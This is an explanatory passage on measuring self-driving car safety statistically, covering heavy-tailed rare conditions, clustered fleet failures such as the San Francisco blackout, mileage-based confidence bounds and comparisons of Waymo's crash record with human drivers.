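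Longer tests reduce the skew. With ten million miles, the chance of measuring less than half the true rate falls to about 6 per cent. This assumes that smoky miles occur independently of one another, which is unlikely when the smoke comes from fires.

### Datasets with too many hard cases

Rare conditions take so long to appear that test teams often look for them on purpose. Koopman, Kane and Black note that simulation campaigns commonly give known rare events more weight than they have in the operational profile. A raw failure count from such a campaign is too high, as it was when half of the invented vehicle's test miles were smoky.

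In *Dash2Sim*, for example, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark made entirely of roadworks by turning dashcam videos of work zones in 17 US cities into simulated driving scenes. They ran five planning programs (planners) in 2,201 of the scenes. When the other simulated vehicles did not react to the car, the safest planner had a collision in 2.2 per cent of scenes and the worst in 51.8 per cent.

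The full collection covers 724.5 kilometres in 4,244 scenes, or about 170 metres per scene. If the tested scenes are of similar length, the safest planner had a collision roughly every 8 kilometres. To calculate its collision rate in everyday traffic, an analyst would also need to know how much driving takes place in work zones and how often the planner crashes elsewhere.

Knowing the true share of driving that takes place in work zones would not fully correct the estimate, because the scenes are not a representative sample of work zones. Every video shows a human driver getting through without an at-fault incident. Ghosh and colleagues also kept only the scenes in which a replay of the human's path scored above 90 out of 100, and they gave the planners the true positions of all objects, which rules out perception errors. The collision shares may therefore be too low for work zones, even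 though they are far too high for driving in general.

Enrichment can also change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose engineers update the invented vehicle so that it fails in a quarter of smoky miles instead of half, but the update raises its ordinary failure rate from one in ten million miles to one in a million. The true rate roughly doubles, from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. On a dataset in which 1 per cent of the miles are smoky, the measured rate halves, from 0.005 to 0.0025. A team that used this dataset to choose between the versions would release the less safe one.

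### One rare condition or a thousand

So far, smoke alone has accounted for most of the invented vehicle's risk. Suppose instead that smoke never occurs, but 1,000 unrelated conditions do, such as ice falling from a truck, a loose horse or a traffic light on its side. Each occurs on one mile in a billion, and the vehicle fails in half of those miles. Together they still make up one mile in a million, so the failure rate is still 6 × 10⁻⁷. A distribution has a heavy tail when very many conditions are individually rare but together too likely to ignore.

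Without repairs, the vehicle fails about five times in ten million miles whether the cause is smoke or the thousand conditions, so engineers can't tell the two situations apart by counting failures. The difference appears when they repair each fault after the first failure it causes.

Zhao and colleagues give a formula for this process, which they adapt from a 1998 model of software testing. They call a set of inputs that cause failure a failure region, and they write q for the probability that a random input falls in it. A single random test misses the region with probability 1 − q, and t tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^t. In that case the fault remains and the failure rate is still q. Otherwise the engineers have found and removed the fault, and its failure rate is zero. The expected rate after t tests is therefore

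q · (1 − q)^t.

With several separate regions, the expected remainders add up:

Σ qₖ · (1 − qₖ)^t, summed over all conditions k.

For the invented vehicle, q is a condition's share multiplied by the failure probability in that condition. Smoke has q = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, and each of the thousand conditions has q = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows how much of the rare-condition risk remains on average.

| Miles driven with repairs | Risk left, smoke only | Risk left, 1,000 conditions |
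|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 61% | 99.95% |
| 10 million | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 million | almost 0 | 95% |
| 1 billion | almost 0 | 61% |
| 10 billion | almost 0 | 0.7% |

After ten million miles, the engineers have almost certainly found and repaired the smoke fault. If there are instead a thousand triggering conditions, they have correctly repaired the faults for about five of them, and the vehicle is hardly safer because the other 995 remain.

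The repair log can help the team tell whether smoke was the only serious problem. If it was, failures nearly stop after one repair, but if the tail is heavy, new kinds of failure keep appearing at almost the same pace. Statisticians use this pattern to estimate the unseen share, the total probability of conditions that have not yet appeared.

The formula also implies that the expected remainder from one fault after t miles is largest when q is about 1/t. Much more frequent faults are probably gone, and each much rarer fault adds little. The expected remainder from one fault can never exceed about 1/(e·t), where e is roughly 2.72. After ten million miles, that limit is 3.7 × 10⁻⁸, so an expected remainder of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would require at least 14 faults.

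These results depend on Zhao and colleagues' assumption that a repair removes the whole failure region and creates no new one. If repairs succeed only half the time and the team tries again after each further failure, the factor (1 − q)^t becomes (1 − q/2)^t. After ten million miles, 8 per cent of the smoke risk would then remain instead of 0.7 per cent.

Koopman, Kane and Black call the process "fly-fix-fly", a term from aviation, and warn that a repair can introduce a new fault. To rule out a new fault by driving alone, the team would have to restart its mile count after every repair. Repairing the software until it passes a fixed set of simulations doesn't avoid the problem either, because a slightly different situation on the road may expose another fault.

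### Koopman's ceiling on test-and-fix

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses a larger version of this calculation to argue that driving and repairing may stop making a vehicle safer long before it is safe enough. The example is a vehicle that meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average. Its developers drive it for a billion miles and repair what they find.

In one version of the example, there are 100 possible surprises, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. Over a billion miles, the developers see each about ten times and, with luck, repair them all. In the other version, there are 100,000 surprises, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. Over the same billion miles, the developers see only 1 per cent of them, and repairing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

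The repair formula gives the same answer. With q = 10⁻¹¹ and t = 10⁹, the factor (1 − q)^t is 0.99, so 99 per cent of the risk remains. With 100 surprises, the factor is about 0.00005, which would increase the distance between surprises to about 22 billion miles.

Koopman calls this the "heavy tail ceiling", but he does not conclude that testing is useless. His summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, recommends generalizing from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations. It also calls for vehicles that can detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them. A vehicle that slows down whenever it cannot identify an object could handle many rare conditions that nobody has listed. There would be just as many of these conditions, but the vehicle would be less likely to fail in each, so the total risk would be lower.

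### Reasons to doubt so heavy a tail

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes 100,000 equally rare surprises, and Koopman gave no measurement showing that roads contain that many. His slide about the real world marks "Heavy Tail Distribution" with a question mark.

Edward Adams studied software faults in large IBM systems around 1980. Zhao and colleagues report that he found more than 60 per cent were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. At first sight this supports Koopman, because most of the faults were too rare for testing to find.

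However, rare faults can make up most of a program's faults and still cause few of its failures. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and 60 of them are 5,000-year bugs, meaning each causes a failure once in 5,000 years on average. Together, those 60 cause one failure in about 83 years. A single fault that causes a failure every five years adds nearly 17 times as much to the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a test method which finds only 5,000-year bugs may do little for safety. The same reasoning is also a reason not to assume that rare faults dominate the risk. Showing a heavy tail in the sense that matters here requires measuring the rare conditions' share of the failure rate, not just counting them.

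A repair may also fix conditions other than the one that prompted it. If engineers teach the vehicle to keep its distance from any truck with loose material on top, they deal with gravel and furniture as well as ice. Suppose the thousand conditions fall into ten families of 100, and one repair fixes a whole family. After ten million miles, 61 per cent of the risk would remain instead of 99.5 per cent, and after 100 million miles, less than 1 per cent would remain. What counts as one condition therefore depends partly on how well the software generalises, which cannot be determined from a list of strange events alone.

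For some kinds of behaviour, researchers can measure the shape of the tail. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits one mathematical curve to recordings of human and automated driving from several continents. According to the paper, the curve matches rare, safety-critical behaviour as well as common patterns, and simulations based on it produce crash rates consistent with accident statistics. The result is encouraging for events such as sudden braking, whose rare cases are extreme values of something the sensors record all the time. It is of little help with downed power lines or people in unusual costumes, which are not extreme values of any measured quantity.

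In a 2026 essay, Koopman argues that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, but that developers need to catch only enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. He answers "Perhaps" to whether they can, and thinks it is "easily a decade away" if it is possible at all. The evidence supports neither his assumption of 100,000 equal surprises nor the opposite assumption that a few repairs will remove most of the risk.

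### When a whole fleet meets the same condition

The calculations above treat every mile as a separate draw, but a single fire covers several streets with smoke, and every car in the area drives into it. Koopman, Kane and Black list other events that affect many cars together, including floods, blizzards, clock changes, coordinated cyberattacks and holidays such as Halloween, when pedestrians look different from those on any other day. The cars also run the same software, so they all share its faults.

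Suppose a fleet of 200 cars drives ten million miles a year in one city. Once every ten years, on average, 100 of the cars each drive one mile through smoke from a fire. Over the long run, smoke still accounts for one mile in a million, and the failure rate is still 6 × 10⁻⁷. But the probability that a year of driving includes no smoky miles is now 0.90, whereas it would be 0.00005 if smoky miles occurred independently.

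Clustering also makes the usual error margins too narrow. Analysts often model failure counts with a Poisson distribution, which applies to events that occur independently at a constant rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. Over ten years, the fleet averages 60 failures, ten in ordinary driving and 50 in smoke. The Poisson standard deviation is therefore about 8, which would put the count between 45 and 75 in most decades.

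The real count depends mainly on the number of fires.

| Fires in ten years | Probability | Typical number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 10 |
| One | 37% | 60 |
| Two | 18% | 110 |
| Three or more | 8% | 160 or more |

The standard deviation is about 50, more than six times the Poisson value, and the predicted range of 45 to 75 contains the actual count in little more than a third of decades. In a decade without a fire, an analyst who sees ten failures in 100 million miles will calculate a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, far below the true rate. The analyst has treated all 100 million miles as evidence about smoke, but the relevant sample size is ten years in which a fire could have occurred.

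Repairing faults after the first failure also works less well when failures cluster. If cars encounter smoke one at a time, engineers can repair the software before the next encounter. But during a fire, about 50 cars may fail within an hour. Koopman, Kane and Black therefore warn against assuming that losses will stay small between a fault's first appearance and its repair.

In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes Koopman on the failures that a good average can hide. If 98 per cent of the cars in a fleet of 1,000 respond correctly to an emergency, 20 do not. Human drivers also make mistakes, but they react differently from one another, whereas identical software tends to repeat the same mistake.

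### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote employee that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

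*Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі замерли*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, reports that robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times. SFCTA, the San Francisco transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800 cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

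Waymo already had a rule for dark traffic lights, and the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. In this blackout, more cars needed help at the same time. Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified that the cars had little trouble early in the blackout but ran into difficulty as it continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At the time of a March 2026 hearing, the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*.

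A support team that can answer 60 requests a minute keeps up when stopped cars send 50 a minute. If they send 90 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after 20 minutes a new request waits ten minutes. The probability that a car gets stuck at a dark signal therefore depends on how many other cars are at dark signals. A failure probability measured in small outages, one junction at a time, would be too low for a citywide outage, even if the frequency of dark signals were known exactly.

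A crash rate per mile would not have included the long stops, because a stationary car with its hazard lights on has not crashed. A rate of long stops per mile would have shown the problem only faintly. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, so 1,600 stops amount to about one per 60,000 miles. That average does not show that all the stops happened on one day in one city, when ambulances and fire engines most needed clear roads.

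Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars need not request help at each dark signal, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This change addresses one cause of mass stoppages, but a new trigger affected many cars at once over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in the city ran out of charge and blocked traffic, and that one caught fire after driving over a lit firework.

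An earthquake could combine traffic lights without power, blocked roads and much heavier demand on emergency crews. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that, after the blackout, regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A company cannot provide that proof through ordinary mileage, however much it has.

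### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus stops and extends its stop sign, because children may cross the road. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped buses. GSMinfo reports that police in Austin, Texas, also described such cases, as well as robotaxis that failed to recognise funeral processions or drove into areas that officers had closed.

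Unlike smoke, school buses appear every school day, but mostly in the morning and afternoon and on certain streets. A company that tests at night or in July will collect many miles and encounter hardly any stopped buses. Encounters with stopped buses may be a small but stable share of a year's driving, even though a particular test can include none.

The correct response also depends on small details, as with the construction worker's stop sign. Koopman notes that the stop sign on the side of a bus matters only when it is extended.

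Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He says the reason is unclear, but suspects that bad behavior is hard to remove from systems that learn the whole driving task from data. If so, engineers can know about a fault, have plenty of examples of it and still fail to repair it. The expected risk then falls more slowly than in the repair formula, q(1 − q)^t, or not at all.

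Crash statistics would also give little warning of this fault. Most illegal passes of stopped buses harm nobody, because no child is crossing at the time. If a child steps out during one pass in 1,000, a fleet can make 100 such passes and still have a 90 per cent chance of no crashes. Counting illegal passes would reveal the fault after the first few.

These cases are also relevant to the argument over the heavy tail. Buses, dark signals and closed streets are recurring conditions, not events that occur once in 100 billion miles, which suggests that much of the present trouble comes from faults that testing can find. This evidence is weak, though, because police and journalists are more likely to notice one recurring problem than a thousand different one-off failures that do as much harm.

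### Floods and work zones

Heavy rain in November 2026 flooded parts of San Francisco up to three feet deep, and several Waymo cars stalled in traffic, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Floods cluster in time, like the fires in the example, so a fleet can drive through several dry winters without meeting deep water and then have multiple cars enter it on the same afternoon. The number of storms is therefore a better measure of exposure to this risk than the number of miles. The crash rate also doesn't count cars that stop in the water without hitting anything.

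Ghosh and colleagues describe work zones as a persistent failure mode for commercial driving systems even in 2026. Work zones cluster by place, and a closed lane may stay in position for weeks, so a car whose route includes it passes the same cones every day, while a car two streets away never does. A thousand trips past one site are therefore closer to one observation than to a thousand, and a vehicle that handles that site well may fail at the next.

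The planners that Ghosh and colleagues tested often failed to make the lane changes that temporary layouts require. One of them, PlanTF, collided in 4.3 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.7 per cent for the planner with the best overall score. But PlanTF's overall score was 17.7 out of 100, against 57.5 for the best planner, and its main weakness was that it made little progress. A car that stops in front of the cones and stays there will rarely hit anything, so ranking planners by collision rate would place it among the better ones.

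## Estimating the rate from miles driven

A car driven in its real service area encounters operating conditions about as often as they occur there, so its failures per mile estimate the failure rate λ without a list of conditions or their probabilities. But serious failures are so rare that a useful estimate may take hundreds of millions of miles.

### The failure-free bound

Suppose a car drives n miles without a failure. If its failure rate is λ per mile and each mile is an independent draw from the operating distribution, the chance of such a clean record is

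(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn).

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. The 95 per cent bound is the rate at which the chance falls to exactly 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A million miles without a failure therefore supports a claim of at most three failures per million miles. The invented vehicle has a 55 per cent chance of driving that far without a failure. Its real rate is 0.6 per million, so the claim would be true even if the car had never encountered smoke. The bound allows for conditions that nobody has seen, because a condition that caused many more than three failures per million miles would probably have caused one during the test.

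Engineers can calculate the bound without describing the distribution of operating conditions, but the test miles must be drawn independently from that distribution. Miles are not independent if, for example, the same smoke reaches a hundred cars at once. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a car with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. It is not the probability that the tested car's rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the engineers knew before the test.

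If failures do occur, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

### Kalra and Paddock's mileages

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far automated vehicles would have to drive to prove their safety. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet must drive

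n = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

This is the shortest possible test, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the fleet does have fatal crashes, it must drive until there are enough of them to estimate a rate. The standard deviation of a count of x events is about √x, so the 95 per cent margin is 1.96·√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. For a margin of 20 per cent, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. If the cars are about as deadly as human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. If they were twice as safe, it would take twice as many miles.

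| What the fleet must show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driving the 11 billion miles in the last row would give an 80 per cent chance of proving the fleet's advantage. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50 per cent.

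All these figures assume a constant failure rate and a human benchmark that is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock note that the benchmark changes over time, and that American roads had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. They also use the average for the whole country, which suits a car that can drive anywhere but not one restricted to a few cities.

Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers in which the software researcher Derek Jones objected to the fleet of 100 cars. He called the 400 years "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove before mass release. A hundred thousand cars on public roads are already a mass release. Both points are correct,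 since large fleets have made some of these tests practical, but only after the cars began carrying the public. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as driving more than 4 million miles a week, at which pace 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years.

### ISO 21448's required driving distance

In an example, ISO 21448 uses the failure-free bound to set a test distance for automatic emergency braking, which brakes for the driver when a collision seems imminent. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this example in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The hazard is that the system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the car behind hits the braking car. The system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

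The assessor takes the distance M that all vehicles drive in a year and the number A of rear-end collisions in that year. The average distance between collisions is

B = M/A.

To be cautious, the assessor uses the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A. With a safety factor y of at least 1, the acceptable rate of false braking is A_H = 1/(y·B), and the required distance without a false braking event is

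τ = −ln(α)/A_H,

where 1 − α is the confidence level.

In a hypothetical country with 3 trillion vehicle miles and 1.5 million rear-end collisions a year, B is 2 million miles. With a safety factor of 1, the test car must drive 2.2 million miles for 67 per cent confidence (the level in ISO's example), 6 million for 95 per cent and 9.2 million for 99 per cent. The distance for 99 per cent is about 4.2 times the distance for 67 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues give this ratio as 4.6, which would fit a starting level of 63 per cent.

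A confidence level of 67 per cent is a weak safeguard. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit passes one test in three, and a company that ran the test up to three times without changing the system would have a 70 per cent chance of passing at least once. For this reason, a company may not extend a failed test until it passes. A strict test, however, fails many acceptable systems. At 95 per cent confidence, a system with half the permitted failure rate passes only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74 per cent.

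Most false braking harms nobody, so the standard allows the assessor to convert the limit on harm into a looser limit on the behaviour:

R_HB = A_H ÷ [P(exposed) · P(not controllable) · P(severe)],

where each probability is conditional on the step before it. If another car is close behind in 20 per cent of false braking events, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10 per cent of those, the product is 0.02, assuming that every collision counts as severe. The limit on false braking becomes 50 times higher, and the 6 million miles shrink to 120,000. However, the operating distribution has now come back into the calculation, because the share of events with a car close behind depends on where and when people drive. If the true product is 0.1, the limit is five times too lax.

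The test route raises the same problem, so Betschinske and colleagues require a separate argument that it covers the relevant known and unknown scenarios.

For cars that drive themselves, the same derivation leads to distances that no company could test before release. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much road testing for cars that may still ask a human to take over as for current driver assistance. That amount is feasible, but it is not derived from a tolerable crash rate.

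### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest record of driving without a human behind the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million such miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

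| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, assuming the human rate is known. They reflect only chance variation, and would be wider if crashes clustered or if the benchmark were wrong.

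The 82 per cent reduction is an average over very different kinds of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 169 and 88, a reduction of 48 per cent. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, so the average reduction could be smaller in a city with more stop-and-go traffic.

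The precision of a comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends on the number of Waymo crashes because, as Waymo points out, the smaller group limits the precision. In Waymo's example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the interval hardly changes whether the human benchmark covers 100 million miles or 17.8 billion. Waymo's 271 million miles include enough injury and airbag crashes for the comparison, although people often object that the mileage is too small next to the billions of miles that humans drive.

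### Outcomes with too few events

Serious injuries are frequent enough to compare rates for the whole fleet but not for every city. Waymo had none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so the 3/n bound applies in those cities.

| City | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human one, but the Atlanta record is also compatible with a higher rate. In an earlier statement quoted by CleanTechnica, Waymo said that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its cars drove in Atlanta, while its cars had none. A driver with the human rate would have had a 30 per cent chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

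The largest gap in the data is deaths, which Waymo does not report separately because it does not yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference. Waymo has only now reached 271.3 million miles, about the distance required by Kalra and Paddock's shortest test. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate. Even if a fleet had no deaths, the test would show only that it was no worse than the average. After one death, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The national figure also includes motorways and country roads, so the right benchmark for city streets may be different.

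Waymo also cites evidence such as a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that the cars will prevent many deaths in the kinds of crashes human drivers already have. The simulation doesn't cover deaths that only an automated car would cause, because every case was based on a crash involving human drivers.

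### Independent checks and other operators

In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. *Rise of the machines*, led by Eric Teoh, uses the crash reports that operators must send to the federal road safety agency. The reports include very minor contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged which crashes people would normally report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), they judged 22 per cent of 736 crashes to be reportable.

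Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Allowing only for chance variation, the true reduction could be anywhere between 60 and 76 per cent.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate lower than human drivers' by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher, but that figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the Austin figure by about 50 percentage points.

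Waymo's crash rate is lower in both analyses, but by different amounts. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS finds 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. These figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and outcomes. Any estimate of how much safer Waymo is depends on which crashes count as failures.

Failures can also be defined by insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo vehicles had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The data come from outside the police system, but the analysis is not fully independent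 because the insurer Swiss Re did it with Waymo.

No comparable rate exists for the other companies in the IIHS data because the researchers had mileage only for Waymo. Carrier Management lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all the rest. Ten crashes would match the human rate if the cars had driven 2.5 million miles, but would be only a quarter of that rate if they had driven 10 million.

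*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated cars and human drivers, because the mileage needed to calculate rates is missing. A language model sorted the operators' crash descriptions into the types used in a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times it was hit from behind, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

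The mix of crash types can't be used to estimate the crash rate, however, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. These results are also weak evidence about Waymo's competitors. Counting only reports that list no operator as driverless gives 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, and 455 of them are Waymo's, because Cruise recorded a remote operator instead. Jang also includes the remote-operator cases, which adds 120 crashes, but most of the sample is still Waymo's.

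### What the adjusted benchmark corrects

A robotaxi fleet may work mostly in dense districts, where human drivers also crash more often. Waymo therefore divides each area into small map cells and weights the human crash rate by its own mileage:

H = Σ w(j) · h(j),

where h(j) is the human crash rate in cell j and w(j) is the fleet's share of miles there.

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20 per cent of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. An autonomous fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown has three, slightly more than the human average. But if humans also did 70 per cent of their driving downtown, their average would be 4.8. The fleet's crash rate is 37.5 per cent lower than that.

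Waymo also restricts the benchmark to passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because the fleet's own count is per vehicle. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would understate the human rate by almost half.

Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages, even though crash rates are higher late at night. To account for crashes that people don't report, Waymo corrects the benchmark for injury crashes by assuming that 32 per cent go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without this correction, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo's advantage there look smaller than it is.

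Empty cars are another difficulty, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, while every human-driven car has at least a driver. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In Jang's comparison of crash severity, somebody was injured in 14 per cent of driverless crashes with an empty car, 44 per cent of those with passengers and 66 per cent of crashes involving human-driven cars. Empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone.

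Waymo accepts that part of the benefit comes from empty cars, but notes that it also counts injuries outside the car and that airbags deploy in empty cars too. By a rough calculation, if all of Waymo's crashes had the injury share that Jang found for occupied cars, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles. That would still be 72 per cent below the benchmark, which supports Waymo's reply.

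Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for example by comparing easy driving with an average that includes dangerous conditions. The location adjustment answers part of this objection, but the benchmark still includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo replies that it aims to measure the effect on present traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Its data can therefore support the claim that replacing average driving reduces injuries, but not the claim that the car is safer than a careful driver.

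### New cities, winter and new software

Weighting the human rates h(j) by the fleet's routes makes a past comparison between the fleet and human drivers fairer. It does not predict the fleet's rate under a different distribution of conditions, because that would require the vehicle's own failure rate in each condition, and the weighting adjusts only the human average.

Waymo's results show that a percentage reduction measured in one city can't be reliably applied to another. In San Francisco, its injury crash rate is 90 per cent below the human benchmark of 6.71 per million miles. The same reduction from the Los Angeles benchmark of 2.49 would give a rate of 0.25, but the actual rate is 0.86, more than three times as high. Waymo's own rate varies less than its percentage reduction. It ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold.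 The large reductions in all five cities are a good reason to expect one in a sixth, as Waymo does, provided that the sixth is similar, but they aren't enough to predict how large it will be.

Winter is harder to account for because the present cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither Waymo's data nor the human benchmark covers it. The 271 million miles driven without snow are compatible with any failure rate in snow. If 5 per cent of the miles in a northern city were snowy and the car had 20 injury crashes per million miles in those conditions, its overall rate would be about 1.6 per million instead of 0.67, even if its rate on the other miles stayed at 0.67. Freeways are a similar gap, since Waymo and IIHS both leave them out of their comparisons.

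The record also combines many software versions. Koopman argues that every update, and every change in the surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. Les Chambers, a systems engineer, goes further and holds that changing one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates all claims based on past operation. Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine versions when studying safety technology, that most of its miles are recent because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each part. It also evaluates each new release separately before using it, so it does not rely on the crash record alone.

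Chambers's position is too strict, since a small change usually leaves most behaviour as it was. But the crash record doesn't measure how much stays the same. Suppose a new release drives 4 million miles a week for four weeks, and its rate of serious crashes is ten times Waymo's past average. It would cause about 1.8 serious crashes on average in those 16 million miles, and would have a 17 per cent chance of causing none. The fleet averages about 11 injury crashes of any kind in the same distance, so a doubling would probably be noticeable within the month. A fault in a new release that causes only rare, severe harm would therefore take longer to detect from driving data than one that causes common, minor harm.

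Strigini compares the problem with aviation. Past statistics show that most large airliners had low accident rates, but a regulator certifying a new type has to judge whether it will have a low rate too. Robotaxi data provide good estimates of past rates of injuries and airbag deployments in five cities. Using them to estimate rates for the next release or the next city also requires an argument that the change will have little effect.

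### Attempts to shorten the drive

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance a company must drive in road tests. Lowering the confidence level is the simplest, but it increases the chance of approving an unsafe system.

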